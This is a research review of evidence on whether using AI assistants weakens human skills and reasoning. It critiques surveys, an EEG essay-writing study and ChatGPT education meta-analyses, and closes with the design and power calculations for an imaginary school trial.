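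Two workplace studies offer evidence against atrophy. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose customer-support agents resolved 15% more issues per hour after they were given an AI assistant. When the system went down, the agents kept part of this gain. In the other study, a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved the drafts of junior lawyers most. On a later task without AI, the benefit was mostly among senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain. People who already have a skill may be better able to learn from what the AI produces. Neither study rules out atrophy over several years or in particular parts of the job.

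### Does the ability come back?

None of these researchers measured how quickly a lost ability returns with practice. Pedersen and colleagues come closest, but they report a single rate for the whole period after the detector's removal. The experienced doctors performed the colonoscopies in that period an average of about four months after those with AI, so a dip that lasted two weeks would barely affect the rate.

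To have an 80% chance of detecting a recovery from 22.4% to 28.4%, researchers would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies at each of the two times compared. That is more than the four Polish centres contributed in either period.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular practice with the AI switched off, and another letter in the same issue recommends the same for trainees. Neither cites a trial of how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors were already doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so if their skills did decline, that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

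## Has AI use been shown to weaken reasoning in general?

The trials so far mostly tested skills that people had just practised, such as solving fraction problems or using a programming library. Many headlines claim more broadly that AI is making people worse at critical thinking. People usually support this claim with three surveys and an experiment that recorded brain activity. None of these four studies used an established test of reasoning.

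### How researchers test reasoning

The shortest well-known test is the cognitive reflection test, which the decision researcher Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each of its three problems has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the correct answer is 5 cents. The test measures whether people check their first answer, but also some arithmetic skill. Three problems give only a coarse score, and many people have seen them before, so the test is awkward to use on the same people before and after months of AI use.

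Employers, especially law firms, use the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal to select staff. Its multiple-choice questions cover drawing inferences, recognising assumptions, deduction, interpreting evidence and evaluating arguments. A question on assumptions might give the argument that a town should build a cycle path so that fewer people drive to work, then ask whether this assumes that some drivers would cycle if they had a path, which it does. Because the question states the possible assumption, a good score doesn't show that someone would notice such an assumption unprompted in a newspaper.

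The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment partly fills that gap. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) describes it as a set of 25 open-ended and 25 multiple-choice questions about realistic situations. They test skills such as analysing arguments, testing hypotheses and estimating likelihoods. Suppose a school finds that pupils who eat breakfast get better marks, and plans free breakfasts to raise everyone's marks. Someone might recognise "Do the families differ in income?" as a useful question when it appears in a list, but not think of it unaided. The difference could matter for AI users, who may still recognise good arguments after they have stopped producing their own.

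People's ratings of their own thinking are a poor substitute for tests of reasoning, though they are much easier to collect. Someone can question sources often but badly, and people who reason poorly may not be able to tell. The Turkish students who used GPT Base didn't notice that it had hurt their learning. AI could also change the standard people judge themselves by. Someone who watches a chatbot list six objections to a plan may think less of their own reasoning, even though it is as good as before.

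### What the surveys asked

Gerlich's survey of 666 people in the United Kingdom found that those who used AI more had lower critical-thinking scores. Gerlich cites the Halpern test as one basis for the questionnaire, but all eight critical-thinking questions in the appendix are self-ratings on a six-point scale. For example, participants rated how often they compare several sources and how confident they are that they can tell fake news from real news. Unlike the participants in Rani and colleagues' study, they did not have to judge an actual news story.

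Four of the eight questions are about AI itself, such as whether the person questions the assumptions behind information from AI tools. Someone who distrusts AI will probably use it less and question it more. That would produce a negative correlation between AI use and "critical thinking" even if AI had no effect on anyone's reasoning.

Gerlich also argues that AI lowers critical thinking partly by increasing cognitive offloading. But the five questions used to measure offloading are about search engines, smartphones and other digital devices, and none mentions AI.

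In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in office and professional work, and collected 936 examples of tasks. For each task, the workers reported whether they had thought critically, and whether AI had made mental activities such as analysing and evaluating take more or less effort. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Lee and colleagues also found that workers shifted from doing tasks to overseeing them. For example, AI made it easier to gather information, but workers then had to check it.

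Lee and colleagues studied visible signs of critical thinking because people find it hard to observe the thinking itself. They point out that someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may have carefully judged that it needed no changes. Their idea of critical thinking is also broader than the one behind the Watson-Glaser test, and the examples they gave participants included checking the tone of a generated email.

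The study cannot show that anyone lost a skill, because the workers answered one survey and did no task without AI. Making less effort with AI doesn't tell us how well people reason without it. People also make less effort when they multiply with a calculator, which doesn't tell us whether they have forgotten how.

Some press reports said otherwise. *AI might already be warping our brains* (Berger, 2025), in Fortune, presented the survey by Lee and colleagues as a warning that AI might be leaving people's judgment "atrophied and unprepared". Al-Sibai's Futurism article (2025) went further with the headline *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*. The words "atrophied and unprepared" come from the study's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarise an argument about automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. Her argument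 was a reason for doing the survey, but the survey did not test it.

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, come closer to asking about lasting change. They distinguish a student who uses AI to get past one hard problem from a student whose routine use leads to a general unwillingness to think things through. They surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities about their habits in coursework. Students whose reported AI use was one standard deviation (SD) higher rated themselves 0.41 SD lower on critical thinking, 0.66 SD lower on reflection and 0.21 SD lower on the need to understand why things work.

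The critical-thinking questions came from a published scale that measures how willing people are to consider other views and question evidence. Choudhuri and colleagues confirmed that students answered related questions consistently, but this doesn't show that students who rate themselves highly reason well.

We can infer little about test scores from correlations with self-ratings. Suppose that students' ratings of their own critical thinking correlated at +0.4 with their scores on the Halpern test. If AI use correlated at −0.41 with those self-ratings, its correlation with test scores could mathematically be anything from almost −1 to +0.67. Values near either end are unlikely, but we couldn't tell from the self-ratings alone whether the correlation is positive or negative.

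### What else could explain the correlations?

Students who dislike working things out may turn to AI more often. Choudhuri and colleagues modeled AI use as affecting critical thinking, but their data did not determine the direction. AI use is the only direct predictor of critical thinking in their model, so the −0.41 is in effect a plain correlation and would be the same if they had modeled the effect in reverse.

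Choudhuri and colleagues include enthusiasm for technology, tolerance of risk and confidence with computers in their model, but only as influences on AI use, not as separate influences on critical thinking. They therefore can't rule out that these traits affect both. They say they report associations, not causes, but they suggest a "cognitive debt cycle" in which AI use weakens students' habits and weaker habits lead to more AI use. Their survey questioned each student only once, so it can't show a cycle. Following the same students for several terms could at least show whether their AI use or their habits changed first.

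Age could explain part of Gerlich's result. Younger people in the survey used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower, and both differences might have existed even if AI use had no effect on critical thinking. Gerlich writes that the main regression controls for demographic variables, but the published predictors include education and not age. The sample was also unusual. Gerlich recruited people through social media, and 323 of the 666 had a doctorate.

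The size of Gerlich's correlation is unclear too, because the article gives two sets of figures for the same three relationships:

| Relationship | Correlation in one table | Correlation in the next table |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and cognitive offloading | +0.89 | +0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Cognitive offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. A correlation of −0.68 would mean that AI use alone accounts for 46% of the variation in critical-thinking scores. But Gerlich's regression, which includes AI use and several other predictors, accounts for only 24%. If all these results use the same scores, the −0.68 must be wrong, while −0.49 fits well. A more flexible statistical model accounted for 37% of the variation in the data used to build it, but only about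 12% in the data Gerlich held back to test it.

In September 2025 the journal published Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) because a table about "deep thinking activities", such as reading books and solving puzzles, had duplicated the table about critical thinking. Gerlich says the conclusions are unaffected. The corrected tables still give the same figures for education, although they should describe different outcomes. Those figures fit the published spread of answers to the deep-thinking question, so the critical-thinking table is probably still wrong. That table also has no row for AI use, although the article cites it as evidence that heavier users scored lower.

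Despite these problems, people who use AI a lot probably do tend to describe themselves as less critical thinkers, since Gerlich and Choudhuri et al. both found this correlation in quite different groups. The reason for it is still unknown.

### Essays and brain recordings

In an experiment for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people at universities around Boston while they wrote short essays. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025) reports that the participants had 20 minutes to answer questions such as whether we should always think before we speak. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used Google without AI answers, and the third had no internet access. Each group kept the same conditions for three sessions.

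Kosmyna and colleagues recorded participants' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the head to measure tiny voltage changes from the brain. They used the recordings to estimate connectivity, or how closely activity at different places on the head was linked. Connectivity was strongest in the group that wrote without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting from essays they had finished minutes earlier.

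These results mainly describe what people do while they have the tool. Asking ChatGPT to write a paragraph is a different task from composing one, so a difference in brain activity is unsurprising. People may also struggle to quote sentences they didn't write, even if their memory and reasoning are fine. In the Scientific American article, reprinted from Nature, Kosmyna cautions that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can reflect deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or being overwhelmed.

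Only the fourth session provides evidence about whether an effect lasts after people stop using the tool. Eighteen of the 54 participants took part. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had worked without tools used ChatGPT. Brain connectivity rose in the former ChatGPT users, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start.

The 18 people were split between two groups, with about nine in each. A comparison that small has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 1.4 standard deviations or larger. The former ChatGPT users had also missed three sessions of practice at writing these essays unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues did not record them writing unaided before they used ChatGPT, so the gap between the groups can't show that they lost anything.

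Another problem, according to Georgetown University neuroscientist Adam Green in the same article, is that people in the fourth session wrote about a topic they had already covered, which may use the brain differently from writing about a new one. Green also noted that brain connectivity rose in people who switched *to* ChatGPT, the opposite of what one might expect if the tool simply reduces mental engagement.

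Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in their *Commentary on Kosmyna* that the study needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but even an 80% chance would have required about 100. They also note that some comparisons of essays on a single topic used only two to four essays per group.

They also found the brain analysis hard to check. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without fully explaining how they chose the pairs or corrected for the number of tests. If nothing differed between the groups, 1,000 uncorrected tests at the .05 threshold would produce about 50 significant results. The paper also contradicts itself about the fourth session. The former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the other group according to the results section, but less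 accurately according to the discussion.

Stanković and colleagues find no strong evidence that using ChatGPT harms performance itself. They note that people who used Google quoted their essays about as well as people with no tools. If handing over more work always built up a "cognitive debt", as the study's subtitle suggests, the Google group should have shown some of it. Evangelista (2026) argues in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, published in a Brazilian journal, that the study's idea of cognition is flawed as well as its technique.

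Kosmyna and colleagues had already stated several limits of their study. The *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website calls the work preliminary and says the results may not apply beyond essay writing. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot" or "harm". That request is hard to reconcile with the website's statement that ChatGPT users did worse "at all levels". The FAQ also says peer review had begun. Refractor later reported that the MIT Media Lab, where Kosmyna works, no longer gives interviews about research that has not been peer reviewed. None of these statements answers the criticisms of the brain analysis.

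An experiment could avoid most of these problems by assigning people to months of work with or without AI and then giving them something like the Halpern test. Northcutt and colleagues' tutoring trial used questions modelled on a well-known reasoning test, but the tutors were preparing people for exactly those questions. In their October 2026 review, Riva and colleagues cite the surveys by Gerlich and by Lee and colleagues when they discuss critical thinking, and say most of the evidence on AI and human abilities covers minutes to weeks.

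### The same claim in reverse

The claim that AI use weakens reasoning in general is a claim of far transfer, like the claim that learning Logo strengthens it. Anyone who doubts that programming, chess or music lessons make people better thinkers should therefore also doubt that relying on AI for some tasks makes them worse thinkers in general. It would be inconsistent to require active comparison groups and delayed tests as evidence of the benefit but accept a survey as evidence of the harm.

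The comparison also gives a rough idea of how large a general effect might be. To detect a general loss from AI use as small as the 0.15 SD advantage of programming lessons over training in the tested skills, a trial would again need roughly 700 people in each group, whereas Kosmyna and colleagues had 18 in each.

A Logo course filled perhaps an hour or two a week with one kind of activity, whereas people can use an AI assistant all day for emails, plans, summaries and advice. Someone who lets it evaluate arguments at work, in the news and at home loses practice at evaluating arguments, which the Watson-Glaser test measures. Worse scores on that part of the test would then reflect the lack of practice. Someone who handed over enough kinds of thinking could get worse at many separate skills, and so at reasoning in general, without any far transfer.

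Sceptics about far transfer have no reason to rule out the possibility that AI use weakens reasoning. They should expect losses in the kinds of thinking a person has stopped doing. They should also expect smaller losses in adults, who have decades of practice, than in children who hand over the same work before learning to do it. None of the four studies tested either prediction.

### Could harm spread through habits?

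AI might also affect habits, confidence or willingness to persist, which may carry over to more tasks than skills do. A habit of giving up after ten seconds can affect work on any problem, while a method for adding fractions is useful only for fractions. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that repeated use trains people to hand a problem to AI before thinking about it. Similarly, people who come to believe that the AI's judgment is better than theirs may stop using their own even when it is good.

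Losing the habit of checking answers could lower scores on a reasoning test without any loss of ability. The bat-and-ball problem, for example, takes only simple arithmetic, and people mostly get it wrong because they don't check. Someone who had stopped checking would do worse on it while still being able to solve it.

The best evidence that AI use weakens reasoning in general comes from experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which people who lost their AI assistant skipped more problems in both fractions and reading, though not always by a clear margin. But each participant did the same kind of task before and after losing the AI, so the experiments show that effort can drop in more than one subject, not that using AI for fractions makes people give up sooner on reading. Liu and colleagues urge caution about treating their results as evidence that AI lowers persistence on all tasks.

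Logo's supporters made the same argument about habits to some extent. Feurzeig's list included treating errors as something to investigate and becoming more aware of one's own thinking. If bad habits spread easily from AI use to the rest of life, good habits from programming, or from a demanding AI tutor, should spread too. Anyone who expects only the bad habits to spread needs to explain why. One plausible explanation, which still needs testing, is that giving up takes less effort than checking, so it may become a habit faster.

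To separate lost habits from lost ability, researchers could randomly assign people to work with or without AI for three months, then give everyone an unaided reasoning test. A second random draw would decide who took the test under ordinary instructions and who was paid for each correct answer. With invented scores out of 100, the results might look like this:

| Test conditions | AI group | Comparison group |
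|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 50 | 56 |
| Paid for correct answers, if AI users have only stopped trying | 60 | 60 |
| Paid for correct answers, if AI users have lost ability | 54 | 60 |

Payment might not be enough to break a strong habit, so another group could get a reminder to check every answer. Researchers could also ask people how sure they were of each answer. If AI users were right as often as the others but less sure of their answers, the harm would be to their confidence.

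To find out whether a habit formed with AI spreads to other tasks, researchers have to test people on a different kind of work from what they did with AI. People who had used it only for writing could try difficult mechanical puzzles a week later, while researchers recorded how long they kept going. Some should work at a computer and others at an empty table, because people may give up sooner only where they are used to asking for help. If AI users gave up early at the computer but persisted at the table, the habit would depend on the setting, and a pen-and-paper exam would not detect it.

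## What do the pooled estimates show?

The two best-known meta-analyses of ChatGPT in education both found large benefits. Deng and colleagues (2025, *Computers & Education*) pooled 62 experiments and found an average effect of *g* = 0.70. Wang and Fan (2025) pooled 51 experiments and found effects of 0.87 for learning performance and about 0.46 for "higher-order thinking". An effect of 0.87 would move an average student to about the 81st percentile. There is reason to be suspicious of an effect that large, because it is nearly three times the 0.3 SD that reviews of randomised trials find for human tutoring.

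The journal retracted Wang and Fan's article on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, of the Arctic University of Norway, had asked for the retraction in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, which lists data-extraction errors and inconsistent reporting. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), they noticed that the article's chart of results implied an average closer to 0.5 than to 0.87. In the journal's *Retraction Note*, the editor reports losing confidence in the analysis and getting no response from Wang and Fan. By the time of the retraction, other researchers had cited the article more than 500 times.

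Deng and colleagues' article has not been retracted. It includes 31 of the 51 articles that Wang and Fan analyzed, so most of that evidence is still in use.

### Averaging tests with and without the AI

Some of the experiments behind both estimates let students use ChatGPT in the final test. In Moneus and Al-Wasy (2024), the AI group translated a text with ChatGPT and the comparison group translated it by hand. If the AI group does better on such a test, that shows ChatGPT can translate, but not that the students learned to.

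Averaging results like this with results from unaided exams produces a number that is hard to interpret. Suppose that AI raises scores by 1.0 SD whenever students keep it for the test, and lowers them by 0.2 SD whenever they take the test alone. A meta-analysis of ten equally large trials would then find:

| Trials that allow AI in the test | Trials that don't | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | +0.04 |
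| 5 | 5 | +0.40 |
| 8 | 2 | +0.76 |

A reader of the second row would conclude that AI improves learning by 0.40 SD, even though every group that took the test without AI did worse. The estimate rises from 0.04 to 0.76 only because more researchers allowed AI in the test.

Someone could make the same mistake with a single trial. Averaging the practice and exam results of the GPT Base students in Turkey would turn their loss on the exam into an overall gain of about 4 points. Aysa Fan cites a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour* that calls mistaking assisted performance for learning an "AI-induced performance illusion".

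In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) reread the experiments in both meta-analyses to count how often the AI group could use ChatGPT during the test. They found this in 7 of the 48 comparisons that measured learning directly in Deng and colleagues' set, and in 8 of 36 in Wang and Fan's. The true numbers may be higher, since many of the articles describe their procedures poorly.

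The seven comparisons that used assisted tests probably inflated the average of 0.70 SD, but they can't account for most of it. If all 48 comparisons counted equally, those seven would need an average effect of 4.8 SD for the other 41 to average zero. If the seven averaged 1.5 SD, which is very large, the others would still average about 0.56 SD.

### How calculator researchers handled this

Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) faced the same problem when they combined 79 reports on calculators in schools, and they analyzed tests taken with calculators separately from tests taken without them. Students who could use calculators during the test scored much higher than those who worked on paper. On tests without calculators, students of average ability who had used them alongside ordinary lessons also did somewhat better than those who had not, except in grade 4, where sustained use appeared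 to hold back basic skills.

Aimee Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies and found that students' skills improved when calculators were part of both the teaching and the testing. When students took the test without calculators, the results were mixed but showed no sign of harm.

A single average over all these tests would have favored calculators and hidden the exception in grade 4. That exception fits Osano's argument that calculators were safe because students learned the basics first, although one bad result among many grades could also be due to chance.

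*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers 23 studies of programming, also separates the two outcomes. AI assistance raised productivity, such as the speed of finishing a task, by 0.33 SD (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58). The estimated effect on exams was 0.14 SD, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.47, which is compatible with a modest loss or a substantial gain. The two intervals overlap so much that we can't be sure the effects differ, but the evidence for faster work is much better than the evidence for learning.

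### Why were the other effects so large?

Lawson and colleagues also checked whether the AI and comparison groups were taught in similar ways. In Deng and colleagues' set, the teaching methods clearly differed in 19 of 63 comparisons, and 18 of these differences favoured the ChatGPT group. For example, that group might get feedback on its work while the other group got none. In another 33, the article gave too little information to tell.

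Lawson and colleagues then looked at the 41 comparisons that tested learning directly and without ChatGPT. ChatGPT users did significantly better in 27 of these. The reviewers could confirm that the groups had the same kinds of teaching, the same practice with the test material and the same study time in only one of the 27. Eleven clearly failed on at least one of these conditions, and 15 were unclear. Across all 41, just two comparisons met all three conditions, with one favouring ChatGPT and the other favouring the comparison group.

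If students who get feedback from ChatGPT learn more than students who get none, that gain is still real, and a school whose teachers have no time to comment on essays may reasonably want it. But the comparison doesn't show that the benefit is specific to ChatGPT, since a teacher's comments or a good answer key might also have produced it. Missing information doesn't prove that a study is flawed, but it prevents anyone from checking.

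Weidlich, Gašević, Drachsler and colleagues had already made a similar criticism of Deng and colleagues in *ChatGPT in education* (2025). They audited some of the same experiments and found that only a small minority precisely described the AI teaching, said what the comparison group did, and used a valid measure of learning. They concluded that the pooled effect could be too high or too low. Weidlich also worked on the later audit, so the two are not fully independent. Deng and colleagues had acknowledged inadequate planning of sample sizes, weak checks of students' starting levels and simplistic measures of learning, but they still reported the average as evidence that ChatGPT helps.

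The tests also often closely matched the lessons. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* examines the studies in two meta-analyses, one on chatbots and one on ChatGPT. Only 12% of the studies used a standardised achievement test, and 10% used a real-life outcome such as course grades. Home-made tests gave larger effects in the programming research, and there is no obvious reason why AI research would be different.

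### Correcting for unpublished results

Six days after Wang and Fan's article appeared, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers posted a reanalysis of its data that corrected for publication bias, the distortion that arises when disappointing results go unpublished. After the correction, they found no evidence of an effect on learning performance or higher-order thinking. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) gives their corrected average as 0.37, so "no evidence" presumably means that the estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero.

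*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* applies the same kind of correction to 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses, which include AI tools older than ChatGPT. The correction cuts the average to about a third of its size. The main estimates now look like this:

| Synthesis | Studies | Average effect | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT, 62 studies | 0.70 | – |
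| Wang and Fan (retracted) | ChatGPT, 51 studies | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* | All AI, 1,840 effects | About 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Boolzen and colleagues (2026) | Generative AI in science and mathematics subjects | – | 0.08 |
| Strohmaier and colleagues | Generative AI in mathematics, 37 studies | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Such corrections depend on assumptions about which results are missing, so none of the figures in the last column is exact. The spread of effects in the 1,840 results is a bigger problem. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's effect would probably fall, runs from −1.5 to +1.9 SD. Many of the extreme results probably come from poor studies. If they don't, about four in ten uses of AI make students worse off, some of them drastically. Either way, an average of 0.20 is almost useless for predicting what a particular tool will do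 in a particular class.

### A meta-analysis that keeps changing

The mathematics estimate in the table comes from *LLAMA LIMA*, a living meta-analysis that Strohmaier and colleagues update every two months. Aysa Fan cites an early version, now out of date, that gave 0.42, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.72, and says it reported substantial publication bias. The average was 0.40 in the third version, 0.57 in the fifth and 0.52 in the sixth, from November 2026, which had an interval from 0.32 to 0.72. None of these three versions found evidence of publication bias.

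Strohmaier and colleagues found no evidence of bias, but this is only weak evidence that bias is absent. Their method starts with a 50% probability of bias, and the 37 studies lower it only to 27%. Allowing for possible bias barely changes the average but extends its interval down to zero.

This is still the most careful of the large positive estimates. When a study reports contradictory data, Strohmaier and colleagues write to its authors and exclude it if they get no answer. For the latest version, they also removed a study that had used another team's data without acknowledgement, which a conventional meta-analysis would still include because it isn't updated after publication.

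The average effect was 0.68 where schools used AI to supplement a teacher's lessons and 0.09 where AI replaced the teacher. Only four studies tested replacement, and the interval for that average runs from −0.35 to +0.52. The true effects also vary widely between studies. If they follow a bell curve, about one in nine is negative.

Strohmaier and colleagues compare studies on 13 characteristics, including the students' age and the year of the technology, but not on whether students could use AI in the final test. Only 3 of the 74 effects come from delayed tests. Those three average an encouraging 0.72, but three results can't establish that gains last. 17 of the 37 studies did not assign students or classes at random. The 12 that randomised individual students had a lower average effect, 0.35, though the difference could be due to chance.

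### How few studies can show a cause

Other reviewers have selected good studies instead of averaging everything. In March 2026, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* identified 20 strong causal studies among over 800 papers on AI in schools. It found that AI often improves students' work while they have it, but that the gains can shrink or disappear when students take a test without it. By November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues had raised the count to 52. Five of the new studies looked at tools for students in American schools, and the earlier review had found no studies of that kind.

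According to Aysa Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026) saw the best learning in designs that left people with a high degree of control. Their review found adequate statistical power in only 21% of 56 studies. Pooling can make up for small samples if the small studies are sound and researchers publish all of them. If researchers don't publish the studies with disappointing results, pooling makes a biased average look precise.

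### Old errors and a new one

Most of the errors in the programming research recur here, including non-random groups, tests close to the training, small samples and missing results. Researchers also confuse the effect of a tool with the effect of the teaching around it, in almost the same way. Swan's pupils learned more from Logo when someone taught them strategies to use with it, and students in the mathematics studies gained more when they had a teacher as well as AI.

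Testing people while they use an assistant is new. In the programming studies, children took planning tests without help from Logo, so researchers never had to ask whether a high score reflected the child's ability or the computer's.

Longer programming courses did not produce more transfer, but the effect of lessons with AI appears to grow with time. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.39 for one hour, plus 0.14 for each doubling of the hours, which would give about 0.8 for eight hours. If the gains came only from the novelty of using a chatbot, they should fade with time, so this is some evidence against that explanation. But Strohmaier and colleagues examined each characteristic separately, and the longer AI courses may have differed from the short ones in other ways, such as having more help from teachers.

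Researchers in the two fields also ask different questions. Supporters of programming had promised that it would improve reasoning, so researchers tested this, and Scherer and colleagues could pool 59 studies. Most AI studies test students on the subject they used AI to learn, and Adak and colleagues found few tests of transfer in the research on AI tutors. The closest to a pooled estimate for general reasoning was Wang and Fan's figure for higher-order thinking, but their article has been retracted.

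## How should a study be designed to answer the question?

"Does AI harm mathematical reasoning?" doesn't say what the AI is being compared with, who uses it or when anyone tests them. A trial could answer this version:

*Students aged 13 and 14 practise mathematics with an AI assistant for an hour a week over a school year. Four months later, how do their unaided scores differ from those of students who spent the same hour on the same problems with ordinary feedback?*

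The trial described below is imaginary. Most of its rules guard against mistakes that misled researchers who studied programming, and the rest guard against problems that have already weakened studies of AI. The trial takes place in England with Year 9 students, who have no public exams that year, so a bad result would harm them less.

### Four ways to spend an hour

Each school contributes four Year 9 classes. After a test in September, someone outside the school draws lots to decide how each class will spend one mathematics lesson a week from October to May:

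- The plain-assistant class works through exercises with a chatbot that gives full solutions on request.
- The hint-tutor class does the same exercises with the same AI model, but its instructions are to give hints and never the solution.
- The ordinary-feedback class does the same exercises with an answer key and worked solutions.
- The usual-teaching class does whatever its teacher would normally do.

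Comparing the plain-assistant and ordinary-feedback classes answers the question above, and comparing the two AI classes shows whether withholding solutions matters. Both assistants should have the same teacher-checked solutions, which only the hint-giving tutor had in the Turkish trial.

The usual-teaching class lets head teachers see whether any of the new approaches beats what they already do, but it can't replace the ordinary-feedback class. If the AI classes beat the usual-teaching class but not the ordinary-feedback class, the extra practice might be the reason, much as extra lessons may explain some of the gains in the Logo research.

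A study that compares people with and without AI should also specify which AI tools, if any, the second group could use. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), which funds trials in English schools, tested an AI lesson-planning tool called Aila with 464 primary teachers. According to the EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, teachers with Aila spent 76% as long on planning as the comparison group, which could use any AI except Aila. In an earlier EEF trial, teachers with ChatGPT took 69% as long as teachers asked to use no AI. These figures don't show that ChatGPT saves more time than Aila, because the comparison group in the ChatGPT trial had less help.

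Researchers running the imaginary trial can't stop students from using chatbots at home, so the trial measures the effect of AI in one weekly lesson on students who may also use it elsewhere. Because the lesson has a fixed length, the trial also can't show what happens when AI lets students stop sooner. Researchers could record homework time as a separate outcome.

Randomising individual students would require far fewer students, but those in the same room would look at each other's screens. The LearnLM trial avoided this by randomising separate tutoring sessions inside a platform. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the screen looked the same whether a human tutor was working alone or supervising the AI. Randomising sessions works well for measuring the effect on the next question, but it can't measure the effect of a year with one kind of help, because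 the same student may get both kinds.

### What should the tests ask?

Researchers studying whether programming skills transfer to other tasks rarely checked first that students had learned to program. In this trial, every class takes a short quiz without AI at the end of each topic to check that students can solve the kind of problem they practised.

The main tests come in June, just after the lessons end, and again in October. Students know in advance that they will work alone. The questions move gradually away from the exercises:

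| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Practised problem, new numbers | Find the line through (4, 1) parallel to 3x − y = 2 |
| Same idea, unfamiliar form | Two taxi firms charge the same per mile but different fixed fees. Can a journey ever cost the same with both? |
| Finding a mistake | One step in this solution is wrong. Find it and correct it |
| New mathematics | Read half a page about an unfamiliar rule, then use it |
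| Reasoning outside mathematics | An established reasoning test, validated for this age group |

The taxi question is also about parallel lines, since two costs that rise at the same rate from different starting points never meet. A student who has memorised a procedure for the first question may not notice this.

If the common-elements account of transfer is right, any effect should get smaller further down the table. A large effect on the reasoning test but none on the practised problems would look more like chance or a change in effort than far transfer. Researchers should choose one main outcome before they start. The unfamiliar questions in October are a sensible choice because they require more than memory but still concern what the students studied.

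Whoever marks the tests shouldn't know which class a student was in. In the trial of the Medly tutor, an AI marked the answers, and the students' own teachers then checked the marks and could change them. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* acknowledges that this doesn't replace independent marking by people who don't know the groups.

### How many classes?

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* at the usual .05 threshold, a trial that randomises individual students needs about

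*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

students in each group. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80%. For an effect of 0.2 SD, *n* = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392.

An effect of 0.2 SD is optimistic for this kind of comparison. Eedi's *How to raise attainment in mathematics* reports an effect of 0.17, which Eedi equates to two months of extra progress, in a trial of its own homework platform with 2,901 Year 7 students. In that trial, 89% of the comparison group used similar platforms. The EEF's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme* reports only one extra month from tutoring software for younger pupils, in a trial with 64 schools. Detecting 0.1 SD would take four times as many students as detecting 0.2 SD.

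The formula also assumes that each student's score is independent of the others, but classmates share a teacher, a timetable and sometimes a disruptive friend. The within-class correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With *m* students per class, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.15, the factor is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6. The trial then needs 392 × 4.6 ≈ 1,800 students, or 73 classes, per group. Doubling the class size to 50 would only reduce this to 66 classes per group, because each class would still have one teacher, and adding students to a class doesn't average out differences between teachers.

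The September test helps much more. If it correlates at 0.7 with the final test, it accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variation in final scores, and the trial needs only 51% as many students:

| Plan for detecting 0.2 SD | Students per group | Classes per group |
|---|---|---|
| Individual random assignment | 392 | – |
| Random assignment of whole classes | 1,800 | 73 |
| Whole classes, with a pretest | 920 | 37 |

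This assumes that the pretest explains differences between classes as well as it explains differences within them. In schools that group students by ability, it would probably explain differences between classes better, which would reduce the required sample size further.

Keeping all 73 classes instead of stopping at 37, and also using the pretest, lowers the smallest effect that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting to about 0.14 SD. Programming lessons had an advantage of roughly this size over training in the tested skills, so the trial would have a fair chance of finding a similar effect on the reasoning test. The trial needs 292 classes in 73 schools, or about 7,300 students.

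Four groups allow six comparisons, and testing all six raises the chance of a false positive. Researchers could name two main comparisons, each AI group against the ordinary-feedback group, and use a significance threshold of .025 for each. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect would then rise to about 0.16 SD.

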